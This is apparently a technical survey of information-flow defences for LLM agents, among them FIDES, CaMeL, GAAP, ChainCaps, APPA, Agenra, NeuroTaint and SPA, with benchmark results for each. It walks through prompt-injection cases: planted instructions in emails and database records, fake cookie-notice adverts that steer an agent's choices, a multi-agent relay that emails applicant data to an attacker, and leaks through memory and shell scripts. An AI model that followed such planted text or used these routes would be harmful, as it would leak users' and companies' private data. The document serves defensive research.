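An agent can forward or summarize data that its planner never reads, because the planner makes the same calls whatever the variables contain. Costa and colleagues classified 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks, 10% of its travel tasks, 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks as data-dependent. Hiding data from the planner should therefore cause the most trouble in banking and Slack.

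### FIDES on AgentDojo

In 2025, Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, which is now well out of date. The attacker knew which tools the agent had and planted instructions to call them. The basic planner put all tool output in its context. A stricter version of FIDES used variables but had no quarantined model and could not inspect their contents.

| Planner | Successful injections without policy checks | With policy checks |
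|---|---|---|
| Basic | 152 | 0 |
| Variables only | 0 | 0 |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 |

Without checks, FIDES can inspect a variable containing an injection and then follow the injection. Hiding the data in variables made this less common, but the checks prevented it. The basic planner with checks was just as secure, so the main benefit of the variables is that the agent can complete more tasks under the same policy.

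The zeros depend partly on what counts as an attack. Under AgentDojo's own scoring, 20 attacks succeeded against the basic planner with checks and three against FIDES. Costa and colleagues excluded calls that the benchmark counted even though the policy had blocked them. They also excluded actions that their policy deliberately permitted, such as creating a calendar event with no other participants, and attacks that changed only the wording of an answer.

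The labels were also unusually well matched to the attacks, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. The result is therefore good evidence that FIDES enforces its policies, but provides little evidence about whether a real organization would label the right fields. Costa and colleagues created variables only for untrusted data. They left private but trusted data in the context and relied on the policy checks to stop leaks, so the test doesn't measure how much hiding private data would help.

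The share of tasks completed without an attack, in percent, shows what the variables gained:

| Suite | Basic, no checks | Basic, checks | FIDES, no checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 50.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 65.0 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 63.8 | 47.6 |

With checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner on average. The travel suite was the exception. The policy allowed many of its actions even in an untrusted context, so the checks did not lower the basic planner's completion rate, and GPT-4o often confused the names of FIDES's variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average advantage grew to 16 points.

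Some of the failures were intended. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids because anyone might have written the file. Some of the successes came from guessing. When a user asked for the price of a new year's gift, the planner with only variables couldn't read any descriptions, so it reported the one transaction dated January 1. In another task, FIDES was supposed to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It changed the password because one amount was high, without reading what the payment was for. That violated no rule about data, but a user wouldn't want an agent to make the decision that way.

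### Manipulated text in a permitted message

None of these designs prevents the quarantined model from giving a wrong answer. In the summary task, one email might contain an instruction to return an empty summary, and the agent would still send the result to the right colleague, as the plan requires. An attacker could also insert a false claim, or praise for a particular hotel. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could block any message containing untrusted text, but this would rule out much useful work. They add that the text keeps its untrusted label, which the software can show to the user.

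The permitted-flow policy still applies to such text. If a stranger's email gets the quarantined model to copy salaries into a summary, the agent can send that summary only to people who may read the salaries. Links need a separate rule, because a link can carry private data to an attacker when the recipient clicks it. In the AgentDojo tests, FIDES therefore blocked messages containing untrusted links unless the agent had decided in a trusted context to send them.

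Manipulated data can also make an agent take the wrong branch of a correct plan, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Many websites show a cookie notice, so a plan for using a browser will usually include a step to close one. An attacker can design an advertisement to look like a cookie notice. The quarantined model then identifies the advertisement as the notice, and the agent clicks on it. The attacker has added no action to the plan, and because the effect of a click depends on what is clicked, a policy on the click tool can't easily distinguish clicking the advertisement from closing a real notice.

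The risk is greater when a permitted message goes to another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL with GPT-5.2 but without policies. The user asked the first agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A second agent fetched the records from a database, where an attacker had planted an instruction to email them to an outside address. Neither agent's planner read the instruction, so both followed their plans. The first agent then put the summary into its request to a third agent that handled messages. The third agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

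Peters-Gill and colleagues solved this problem by dividing each request between agents into two parts. One part is an instruction that the receiving planner can read, and the interpreter refuses it if it depends on any tool's output. The other part contains variables that the planner can't read, together with their labels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with the divided requests. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents used the gap between them. However, GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks even without CaMeL, so the benchmark is probably too easy to show how the designs would perform against a determined attacker.

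### Asking the user who may receive each item

CaMeL and FIDES assume that the user's prompt is trustworthy and that nobody has tampered with the planning model. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, which needs neither assumption. It treats the model's provider as an outside party and withholds private data from the model unless the user agrees to share it. But GAAP protects only confidentiality, so an injection may still make the agent take unwanted actions that don't disclose data without permission.

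GAAP keeps items such as the user's date of birth and passport number in a private database. The model receives the items' names but not their values, and users are supposed to write "given my age" in a prompt instead of stating their age. The model writes a plan in a simple language made up of tool calls and conditional jumps. When an interpreter runs the plan and retrieves an item, it labels the value with the item's name. It also labels data from other tools, for example with the path of the file the data came from.

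Before each tool call, GAAP works out who would receive each item by using annotations, which are short tool descriptions that users or an open-source community would write and check. The annotation for an email tool, for example, identifies the recipient's address as the receiving party. GAAP then looks for a recorded decision about that item and that party. If there is none, it asks the user, for instance, whether to send the contents of `file2.txt` to a particular address, and saves the answer for later tasks. PRUDENTIA, the agent from Kolluri and colleagues, also lets users override a refusal but doesn't save the decision.

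GAAP also keeps a record of what it has disclosed. Suppose the agent checks a user in for a flight, which requires sending the airline a passport number. Later the user asks it to email the airline's confirmation to a friend. The confirmation may repeat the passport number, so GAAP labels it with everything the airline has received, except items annotated as never returned by the airline. Otherwise, the user would have to realize that approving the email might also disclose the passport number.

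If a condition depends on private data, the interpreter gives that data's label to every instruction on either path until the paths rejoin. A refused call returns an error with the same labels, and the plan continues, so an observer can't learn a secret from whether the program halted. If the model must read a result before continuing, it can request the result and write a new plan. This requires the user's permission, and every call in the new plan carries the labels of what the model has read. Giving private data to a quarantined model also requires permission.

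Stanley and colleagues tested seven attacks on each of 20 tasks, using GPT-5.6-Sol. GAAP blocked every attempt to disclose private data. Against an unprotected agent, each attack succeeded on at least one task. Five attacks succeeded on some tasks when another model judged each call, and five succeeded on some tasks against Conseca, in which an isolated model writes the policy. The researchers assembled the tasks and attacks to suit GAAP's threat model, so the comparison is less informative about how the other systems perform in the settings they were designed for.

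GAAP completed two fewer of the 20 tasks than the unprotected agent. It performed about as well as that agent on AgentDojo and 10% worse on AgentDyn, whose tasks often require unexpected steps. AgentDyn's developers had reported that CaMeL completed none of the benchmark's tasks. For both benchmarks, Stanley and colleagues assumed that the user approved every disclosure, so the results don't account for tasks that would fail if a more cautious user refused. Some failures occurred because the model had written instructions too early. In one shopping task, it wrote a plan that ruled out repeating the checkout step, but the shop then required a one-time code and a second attempt.

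Across 100 tasks, GAAP asked the user an average of 1.5 questions per task, compared with 3.8 when it didn't save the answers. Eighty of the tasks were variations on the other 20, which gave it many chances to reuse saved answers. Conseca asked 0.2 questions per task, because its model often classified a disclosure as safe without asking the user. On AgentDojo and AgentDyn, GAAP cost 2.9 times as much to run as the unprotected agent and averaged 188 seconds per task instead of 28.

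GAAP's guarantee is limited by the permissions it collects. Each permission names an item and a recipient but not a purpose, so if the user has allowed the airline to receive a passport number, an attacker could make the agent send it when the airline doesn't need it. Also, only the user grants permissions. If the person who requested the executive summary agrees to share the salary spreadsheet with the distribution list, GAAP will send the summary even though company policy forbids it.

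## How can a policy state which data may go where?

To block the executive summary, a runtime needs a company rule that specifies where salary data may go and still applies after the agent has mixed the figures with other text. Some systems attach a list of permitted destinations to the data. Others restrict the order of tool calls, or require that a particular tool produced the text the agent wants to send.

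### Sink budgets

ChainCaps, which Jiang and colleagues built to prevent permission laundering, gives every value a sink budget, the set of sinks that the value may still reach. It runs as a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers, so developers don't have to change either. A budget consists of privileges, each of which pairs an operation with a scope:

s = (operation, scope)

For example, a privilege might cover web requests to URLs with a certain prefix, or file writes under a certain folder. A budget that contains a privilege also contains every narrower version of it, so data that may go anywhere under `/tmp` may also go to `/tmp/reports`.

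Whoever deploys the agent supplies a manifest for each tool. The manifests set Init(o), the budget of any data that enters from source o, and Pass(t), the largest budget that the output of tool t may have. They also list the effects each tool can have. When the agent proposes calling tool t with arguments a, the proxy computes Req(t, a), the privilege the call needs.

If a tool t computes an output y from the values x₁ to xₖ, the output's budget is

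B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

A call that has an outside effect may run only if

Req(t, a) ∈ B(x) for every value x that contributed to the arguments

The proxy uses a context budget for text that the model writes, which is the intersection of the budgets of everything the model has read. A context budget is a context label that lists destinations.

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the rules with a summary of salary data and public news. Suppose there are three sinks: the user's screen, email and outside web requests. The salaries may go only to the screen, and neither the news nor the summarizing tool has any restriction:

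Init(salaries) = {screen, ~~email~~, ~~web~~} = {screen}

Init(news) = {screen, email, web}

Pass(summarize) = {screen, email, web}

The summary's budget is then

B(summary) = {screen, email, web} ∩ {screen} ∩ {screen, email, web} = {screen}

The agent can show the summary to the user, but the proxy blocks an email to the distribution list because "email" is not in the budget. Translating or shortening the summary first would not unblock the email, since each further step is another intersection and cannot add a sink. A summary of the news alone, written before the agent opened the spreadsheet, would keep all three sinks.

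The theorem that Jiang and colleagues prove states this in general. Let O(a) be the set of sources that contributed to the arguments a. If ChainCaps allows a call without a special exception, then

Req(t, a) ∈ Init(o) for every source o in O(a)

The proof traces each value back to its sources. A value starts with its source's initial budget, and later steps can only remove privileges. A chain of tools therefore can't give a value a privilege that any of its sources lacked. The theorem covers explicit flows that pass through the proxy and assumes the manifests are correct.

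A declassification token makes an exception for one blocked request. Like an approval in SecureClaw, it works only once and only for that exact request. Its signature also covers the history of the data. A company could keep its general ban on emailing salaries and still approve one particular summary.

### ChainCaps in tests

Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps with five models on 82 tasks, running each task three times. Of these tasks, 56 included an attack meant to move restricted data to a forbidden sink, and the other 26 were ordinary work such as writing reports and looking things up. Without ChainCaps, every model completed all the ordinary tasks.

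| Model | Successful attacks without ChainCaps | Successful attacks with ChainCaps | Ordinary tasks completed with ChainCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

The remaining attacks mostly used steps that the proxy could not fully observe, such as writing a script to run later or passing data through shell commands. An attack counted as successful if it broke the source's budget, so the test measures how well ChainCaps enforces its own rule. The tasks also focus on leaks through chains of tools, so the rates in the second column are poor estimates of the rates in everyday use.

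The ordinary tasks may have been easy for ChainCaps as well. It wrongly blocked 45% of a separate set of hard but legitimate scenarios. Resetting the context budget between tasks reduced this to 20%. Removing the budget would avoid more of these refusals, but when this was tested in a replay of 163 recorded runs, the share of attacks blocked fell by 7 percentage points. Removing the intersection rule lowered that share by 17 points.

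### Are ordinary labels too coarse?

Jiang and colleagues argue that one label per value is an awkward way to express such policies, because m independent sinks allow 2ᵐ possible sets of permitted sinks and each set needs its own label. Ten sinks would require 1,024 labels, whereas a budget needs only ten yes-or-no entries. They also replayed recorded attacks through ChainCaps and through a model of FIDES. ChainCaps blocked 24–63% of the attacks and the modeled FIDES blocked 8–24%, depending on which AI model had produced the recordings.

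That comparison gave FIDES only scalar labels, which place each value at a single level such as public or secret. But Costa and colleagues also designed FIDES to use reader sets, which handle the salary example. If only executives may read the salaries, a summary of them can go only to executives. The counting argument also doesn't apply to labels that are sets. Denning's three categories of records produce eight labels, but a computer can store each one as three yes-or-no entries. A sink budget is a label of the same type, with intersection as the join.

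Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that richer labels can encode many policies and that they modeled only part of FIDES. Their result is good evidence against using a single scale of secrecy when different data may go to different sinks, but it doesn't show that budgets outperform reader sets.

Karunanithi (2026), in *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability*, later compared budgets with reader sets more directly by running the same attempted leaks through ChainCaps and the open-source version of *APPA*, whose labels list permitted readers. The two systems made the same decision on all 488,400 paths. Each path started from one source and ended in a web request, so the experiment did not test mixtures of data. The systems differed when Karunanithi added other sinks. If a manifest mistakenly allowed a confidential source to reach the web, ChainCaps still blocked email and file transfers,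 but APPA allowed them because its label now described the data as public.

A budget lists permitted actions, while a reader set lists permitted people, so they suit different rules. A budget can let an executive view salaries on a screen without letting the agent save them to a file the executive could open. A reader set is more convenient for a group chat, because the runtime can compare the current members with the permitted readers. A budget that just lists the chat would still let the agent send data there after an outsider joined.

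### Rules on the order of calls

A policy can also block a dangerous sequence without tracking any individual value. ToolGuardian, from Ravindran and Deochake, writes such rules in Answer Set Programming, a logic language in which software derives conclusions from facts and rules. In their main example, an agent reads records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub. The task permits both calls. In simplified form, the rule that blocks the workflow is:

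```
block the workflow if:
    call I comes before call J, and
    I reads sensitive data, and
    J updates an external service, and
    no exception permits this transfer
```

This improves on the Invariant Labs rule that compared repository names, because it accounts for how sensitive the data is and which way it could move. But it still doesn't check what the update contains. An agent that read the database and then marked a GitHub task as finished would break the rule, even if it disclosed nothing. The rule works much like a context label with two values.

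Ravindran and Deochake tested three versions of the policy on 20 scenarios, eight of which involved several steps. The logic program, a version in ordinary code and a language model with full written rules all made every decision correctly. Without its rules on combinations, the ordinary code let through four forbidden workflows. With the same facts but no explicit rules, the language model made five mistakes, four of which blocked legitimate work. Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the perfect scores mainly show that the software implements the policy as intended.

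Another rule of this type checks for a combination rather than an order. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, a system that records which events depended on which others. Its "toxic flow" policy blocks an email if both untrusted input and sensitive data have entered the agent's context. The policy turns Willison's lethal trifecta into a rule that software can check. Like the trusted action policy, it does not stop careless leaks from trusted sources.

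A policy can also combine labels with call history. In *APPA*, a tool can require that a certain action has already succeeded, such as a manager's review, or that it has not yet happened, so that an agent can't issue the same refund twice. Kravchenko and colleagues, who designed APPA, tested it on 20 office scenarios with many such requirements. None of 600 attacks succeeded, compared with 26–35% under two configurations of FIDES. The FIDES policies did not include the requirements on exact recipients, earlier steps or single use, so the result is better evidence for the value of those rules than for the software that enforces them.

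### Rules on where an argument came from

A message can be the wrong one to send even if it contains nothing secret. In *Agenra*, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) describe an agent that must send Alice the public fields of a private report, once. A trusted tool, `Sanitize`, extracts these fields and labels its output public. A rule that only public data may leave would keep the raw report private, but it would also let the agent send Alice public text written by an attacker.

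Agenra therefore adds an origin rule, which requires that `Sanitize` produced the body of the message. The runtime checks the recorded history of the handle, so the same words from another tool do not qualify. The policy can name other tools, such as one that copies text, that preserve an origin. If p is the required tool and K is the set of tools that preserve its output, a value j has the right origin if either of these holds:

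- tool p produced j
- a tool in K produced j from a single earlier value i, and i has the right origin

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues prove in Lean that the runtime's check matches this definition. A separate rule requires the recipient's address to match the one returned by a designated directory lookup. If the directory later returns a different address, the runtime treats both addresses as untrusted for the rest of the task. An attempt to send uses up the permission even if the mail service fails.

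The original origin rule checked only the last tool, so an agent could run `Sanitize` on an attacker's text and the result would pass. A second rule, that the input to `Sanitize` must come from the private report, prevents this and still allows all six legitimate ways of ordering the task. Neither rule shows that `Sanitize` removes every secret.

The experiments with live agents came before the first origin rule and show why it was needed. Under the original policy, no agent managed to send the raw report. But when Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues replayed the recorded calls, they found five that the policy allowed even though the message body came from the wrong tool. The runtime had enforced the policy correctly, but the policy had no requirement about which tool the body came from. The new rule adds that requirement and rejects all five calls.

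The three types of rule can produce different results for the same email. Suppose a budget restricts the private report to the user's screen, an order rule forbids external messages after a private read, and an origin rule requires the body to come from `Sanitize`.

| Proposed email | Budget | Order rule | Origin rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole private report | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Its public fields, extracted by `Sanitize` | Refuse without a token | Refuse without an exception | Allow |
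| A stranger's public text, when the agent has read nothing private | Allow | Allow | Refuse |

The second row follows from the ChainCaps theorem. No tool can widen a budget, so even a reliable sanitizer needs a token for each release. An origin rule allows routine releases but depends on the sanitizer working. A company might sensibly use both, with an origin rule for standard reports and tokens for unusual requests.

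Rules that limit how often an agent may act are also hard to revise. Suppose an agent may delete objects A and B once each during a task, and the runtime checks the permission for B before the one for A. If an administrator widens the first permission to cover either object, deleting A uses it up. The agent can then no longer delete B, though it can delete A a second time. Agenra includes a checker for such changes. Of 51 revisions that its designers wrote, the checker certified all 21 that kept every existing workflow working and none of the 30 that broke one. A certified change may still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on sending email keeps every existing workflow working but also allows a second email.

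### How much depends on the manifests

All these rules rely on declarations about what the tools do. Jiang and colleagues measured the effect of mistakes by running ChainCaps with manifests of different quality:

| Manifests | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 100% | 100% |
| Written with a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Naive | 27.3% | 50% |

The naive manifests let most attacks through and blocked half of the ordinary work. The percentages match 10 and 3 out of 11, so the test may have used very few attacks. Even so, the drop from 100% to 27.3% is far larger than the effect of removing any single part of ChainCaps in the replay tests. Jiang and colleagues conclude that writing manifests is the main obstacle to using the system, and they supply a program that flags common errors, such as permissions that cover every destination.

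A declaration also has to describe a tool's combined effects. One of the office scenarios for *APPA* has a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. A runtime that checks only the data already in the agent's context would allow the call, since the ledger isn't there yet. Before checking the call, APPA adds the label declared for the tool's data, so it blocks the call before anything is sent. If the declaration omitted the ledger, this check would not block the call.

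### One wrong manifest is enough

The 90.9% figure for checklist manifests may sound reassuring, but Karunanithi argues that the share of attacks blocked is the wrong measure. An attacker needs only one source whose data can leave. If M separate decisions about sources each have a probability p of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is

1 − (1 − p)ᴹ

Karunanithi checked this by generating catalogs of 10 to 400 tools, in which 30% of the tools were confidential sources. Each confidential source had an 8% chance of having a manifest that wrongly let its data reach the web. Karunanithi then tried to send data from every such source to an attacker's address, directly or through one or two other tools.

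| Tools in the catalog | Confidential sources | Attacks blocked | Catalogs with at least one open path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 92.0% | 21.8% |
| 50 | 15 | 92.1% | 71.0% |
| 100 | 30 | 91.9% | 91.2% |
| 200 | 60 | 92.0% | 99.4% |

The share of attacks blocked hardly changes, but nearly every large catalog has at least one mistaken permission. Passing data through more tools did not help, because the intermediate tools in the test had no restrictions of their own to remove the mistaken permission. In a catalog with 60 confidential sources, keeping the chance of any mistaken permission below 5% would require an error rate of less than one in a thousand decisions.

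This calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent, which is unlikely if the same person or model writes many manifests. Karunanithi therefore had 15 language models write manifests for 28 tools. Models that made one mistake tended to make others, so a catalog of 200 tools behaved as if it contained about five independent decisions rather than 60. With the same 8% error rate, 35% of such catalogs had a hole, but those had 13.7 holes on average instead of 4.8. A company that uses one template for all its tools faces the same tradeoff, because it has fewer chances to make a mistake but any mistake affects many sources.

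The models also wrote manifests for 114 real tools from the GitHub, PostHog, LaunchDarkly and Sentry servers. Karunanithi compared these with rules that APPA's developers had written. When the models had only the tools' descriptions, their manifests blocked 89% of attacks, but nine of the 15 catalogs had an open path. Giving the models the company's policy reduced the number of catalogs with an open path to six. Most of the remaining mistakes came from two small models. The three strongest models, all versions of Claude, made only one in 279 decisions, but that mistake left a path open in a catalog that blocked 92 of 93 attacks.

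Testing only one kind of sink can miss most of the tool catalogs that have holes. In another set of simulations, the mistaken permissions covered email, files and the web in the proportions the models had produced. A test of web requests alone found a hole in 30% of the 200-tool catalogs, while a test that also tried email and files found one in 99.4%.

An attacker still has to find an open path and get the agent to use it before any data leaks. Twelve of the 15 models were also small ones that a company would have little reason to choose for this job. But neither point changes the conclusion that one bad manifest can undo many good ones. Karunanithi recommends testing every confidential source against every kind of sink and treating manifests written by a model as untrusted until they pass.

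### Who should assign the labels?

Tool developers know best what their tools do, but few provide that information in a usable form. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 MCP tools and found that only 325 used the optional annotations field and only 7% had descriptions with explicit security information. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) points out that MCP has no field for a server to declare which class of data it is cleared to handle. A client also gets its list of tools from the server itself and typically offers all of them to the model.

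*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes making such tags compulsory. A runtime could then block data tagged "private" from reaching any tool that writes outside the company. The company could trust the tags on tools it builds itself, but would require other tools to be certified or come from a trusted vendor.

Certification needs evidence beyond the developer's description. ToolGuardian estimates what a tool does from its description, its system calls, trial runs with simulated services, and its source code. Ravindran and Deochake tested this on eight legitimate tools and eight malicious ones with harmless-looking descriptions. With descriptions alone, their logic program classified half of the 16 correctly. Adding system calls and trial runs raised accuracy to 88%. Adding the source code lowered it to 81%, because the program then rejected two legitimate tools with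 powerful but proper functions. The sample is small, but the results suggest that observing a tool's behavior is worth the effort.

Language models can draft labels and policies, and in several projects people then check them. SEAgent, the system in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), uses labels that a model generates and people verify. The labels on its agents, tools and databases stay fixed while it runs, which makes its decisions predictable but less precise. In *Environment Steering* (2026), a model writes new data-flow rules for each task, using examples from ten tasks whose rules the researchers corrected. They caution that the generated rules may still be too strict, too permissive or incomplete.

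None of these methods can determine who should see a particular document. A mail tool may return a public newsletter and a salary letter in the same result, and its developer cannot know which is which. It therefore makes sense for tool developers to declare what a tool reads and where it sends data, and for the organization that owns the data to decide who may receive it. Each item in the tool's output can then carry the data owner's label, as FIDES allows.

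### Missing and wrong labels

A runtime also needs a rule for data or tools that nobody has labeled. Treating all unlabeled data as public risks leaks, but treating it all as secret would block much of the agent's work. ChainCaps refuses calls to sinks it doesn't recognize. Until someone writes a manifest, it identifies likely sinks by searching tool names and descriptions for keywords. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the search found every sink but also flagged many tools that were not sinks.

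*APPA* marks unlabeled data as "unknown" and lets the agent continue until a sensitive tool needs the label. A routine the administrator approved in advance can then classify the data, but it can't assign a label looser than a fixed limit. If no routine applies or the classification fails, APPA refuses the call. Developers can therefore label the few tools that matter most first and the others later. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* suggests tagging uncertain cases, such as data that may contain personal information, and having the runtime ask the user about them.

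Wrong labels are more dangerous than missing ones because the runtime applies them as if they were correct. A label that is too strict makes the agent fail at a task, and someone will probably complain, but a label that is too loose lets the agent send the data with no visible error. Automatic checks can catch only some of these errors. Karunanithi found that APPA's software rejects a label that lists both "public" and named readers, because the two contradict each other. It accepts a "public" label on a confidential database, because the same label would be correct for a database that really is public.

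## Which leaks do these checks miss?

A correct label prevents a leak only if it stays with the data until the data leaves the system. The label can get lost where the runtime doesn't track data, for example when an agent saves a note for next week or runs a script that copies files. Developers could close these gaps by extending the same labels to the agent's memory and file system. But a system that tracks only explicit flows, where a secret is copied, will still miss implicit flows, where the secret influences the agent's choices, no matter how many tools it monitors.

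### Paraphrased text

A full context label still applies when the model paraphrases private data. But it can't show whether a particular message contains the data, so it is little help to someone investigating what leaked.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes a tool for that purpose called NeuroTaint. It is an offline auditor that examines the log of a finished run and reports which sources influenced which sinks, so it detects flows but does not block them. In one example, hidden text on a web page leads a research agent to put a patient's diagnosis and treatment in a memo. The agent rewrites the details, so a search for exact phrases from the source finds nothing.

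NeuroTaint looks for evidence of copied content in four ways:

1. It attaches a unique marker to the source's text where it can, and searches the arguments of later calls for that marker.
2. It measures shared wording, and raises an alarm if the longest common subsequence is at least 15% as long as the shorter text.
3. It compares meanings by turning both texts into embeddings, and normally raises an alarm if their similarity reaches 0.60, where 1 is the maximum.
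4. It repeats the comparison for separate passages of the source, because one planted paragraph barely changes the overall meaning of a long page.

Comparing texts by meaning finds many paraphrases, but it can also match two texts that merely discuss the same topic. Most of NeuroTaint's false alarms in tests came from shared topics or from facts the model had already learned.

### Information in the agent's choices

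These comparisons don't help when a source determines which call the agent makes but contributes no text to it. In another example from Cai and colleagues, an agent normally passes its search results to a tool that runs code locally. A planted search result describes a different procedure, so the agent sends the search results to an outside address instead.

NeuroTaint handles such cases with a counterfactual test. Let Π be the recorded run, and let Π′ be the run that would have happened if the source had returned something neutral, such as "No relevant information found". The source influenced call j if

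j is missing from Π′, or args(j, Π′) ≠ args(j, Π)

NeuroTaint uses a second language model to predict the outcome of Π′ rather than running it. It gives this model both versions of the history and asks whether the agent would still have made the same call. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint reports an implicit flow. The test also neutralizes one source at a time, so if two pages contained the same instruction, neutralizing either one might appear to make no difference.

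To measure all this, Cai and colleagues wrote TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios contain a flow from a source to a sink. The score they report, F1, combines precision P (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall R (the share of flows found):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With agents running GPT-4.1-mini, NeuroTaint scored 0.928 and a baseline that the paper calls FIDES scored 0.522. NeuroTaint missed 13 flows and raised 16 false alarms, while the baseline missed 92 and raised 106.

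| Main evidence of the flow | Scenarios | Found by NeuroTaint | Found by the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact marker | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Shared wording | 45 | 45 | 36 |
| Shared meaning | 85 | 75 | 40 |
| One passage of a long source | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Influence on the agent's choice | 40 | 37 | 17 |

The encouraging result in the last row covers only one type of implicit flow. TaintBench defines a source as content that an attacker may control, so these scenarios test whether untrusted text steered the agent. They give little evidence about whether an observer could infer a secret from the agent's actions, as when the porch light coming on reveals that Alex is away.

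The overall score may also overstate NeuroTaint's performance. Cai and colleagues usually set the threshold for similar meaning at 0.60, but used 0.95 for what they call safe-control policies. If those policies belong to the scenarios without a flow, the stricter setting would have suppressed false alarms, an adjustment that is possible only when the right answer is known in advance. On two older benchmarks of unsafe agent behavior, NeuroTaint and the baseline scored almost the same, so the large difference appears only on the benchmark that NeuroTaint's designers wrote.

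The baseline also differs from Costa and colleagues' FIDES planner in ways that affect the comparison. The baseline treats a path from a listed source tool to a listed sink tool as evidence that data moved, while the planner decides from labels. In the planted search result example, the context becomes untrusted as soon as the planner reads the result. The trusted action policy would then refuse the call to the outside address, whether or not anyone could show why the model chose it.

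FIDES would do poorly on TaintBench for another reason. It restricts any call that restricted data might have influenced, so it would flag many scenarios in which no data moved. That is reasonable for a system meant to prevent leaks, but TaintBench counts each of these flags as a false alarm. The baseline also raised no alarms in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. The lack of alarms looks more like a problem with connecting the baseline to those frameworks than a weakness of information-flow control.

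NeuroTaint is most useful for reviewing finished runs, when any leaked private data has already left. The audit adds about a quarter of a second per run, and a stronger model can check the flows it flags. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the 203 flows that NeuroTaint had flagged, it rejected all 16 false alarms and kept 179 of the 187 real flows.

Preventing an implicit flow is easier if the agent's choices appear in a program. *SPA* describes an agent that plans each request in full before running any tool, using a small language with explicit conditions and loops. Like Fenton's machine, it keeps a label pc for the current position in the plan. Inside a branch, the label becomes

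pc′ = pc ⊔ label(condition)

Every call in the branch inherits this label. Suppose a plan reads a private medical result and emails an employer the word "absent" if the result is positive. The word is harmless, but the email carries the label of the medical result, so SPA rejects the plan. SPA checks both branches before the plan reads the result, so the rejection reveals nothing about the patient. A running plan could still leak some information, because SPA stops it if a tool fails or returns data in the wrong format, and private data may determine whether that happens.

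An agent that chooses one step at a time has no program to check, because the branching happens inside the model. To rule out implicit flows, the runtime would have to treat every choice as dependent on everything the model had read. Costa and colleagues found this too restrictive and settled for explicit secrecy, which doesn't cover implicit flows. Better software could rule out these flows for a fixed plan, but a step-by-step agent can act only if the runtime allows them.

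### Memory that outlives a session

Many agents keep notes in a database for later conversations. If the runtime keeps its labels only in working memory, they disappear when the session ends, but the notes remain. In an example from Cai and colleagues, an agent stores a confidential revenue forecast, then retrieves it three days later in a new session and puts it in a report. Without the label, the runtime can't distinguish this from an agent reading its own harmless notes.

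This is an engineering gap. The tracking loop in FIDES already gives everything a tool writes the label of the data that went into it, which would be enough if the database stored that label with the note. NeuroTaint stores the label, but only for its audits. It missed two of the 30 TaintBench flows that crossed sessions or agents and had similar meaning as evidence.

Stored data also creates an integrity problem, which *SPA* illustrates with an invoice. An attacker replaces the payment account on the invoice. On Monday, an agent fetches the invoice and saves the details. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed the day before. The attacker's account number may now look like the agent's own knowledge rather than text it read in the invoice.

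SPA saves each result in three parts:

- the value itself, which the planner never sees
- its confidentiality and integrity labels
- a description for later planners, which gives the format of the result, what it represents and which request produced it

On Tuesday, the planner uses the description to find the invoice and adds a step to retrieve it. That step restores Monday's labels, so the account number is still untrusted. If the payment tool requires trusted arguments, SPA rejects the plan before making any call. An earlier planner wrote the description using only trusted information, so the attacker can't use it to send instructions to the new planner.

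The researchers tested this by splitting the 97 AgentDojo tasks into sequences of two to five requests, where later requests depend on earlier results. The agent used GPT-5.4-nano, a small model.

| Test | Successful attacks without flow checks | Successful attacks with flow checks | Tasks completed without flow checks | Tasks completed with flow checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | 0.4% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 29.0% |
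| Linked requests | 0.3% | 0.2% | 62.5% | 35.3% |

The fixed plans had already stopped nearly every attack, so the checks had little left to prevent. In two of the runs that count as successful attacks on linked requests, SPA had rejected the plan. But the checks greatly reduced the number of completed tasks, mostly by refusing plans that passed data from an outside source to a tool that required trusted input. They would refuse a plan to pay a genuine invoice for the same reason.

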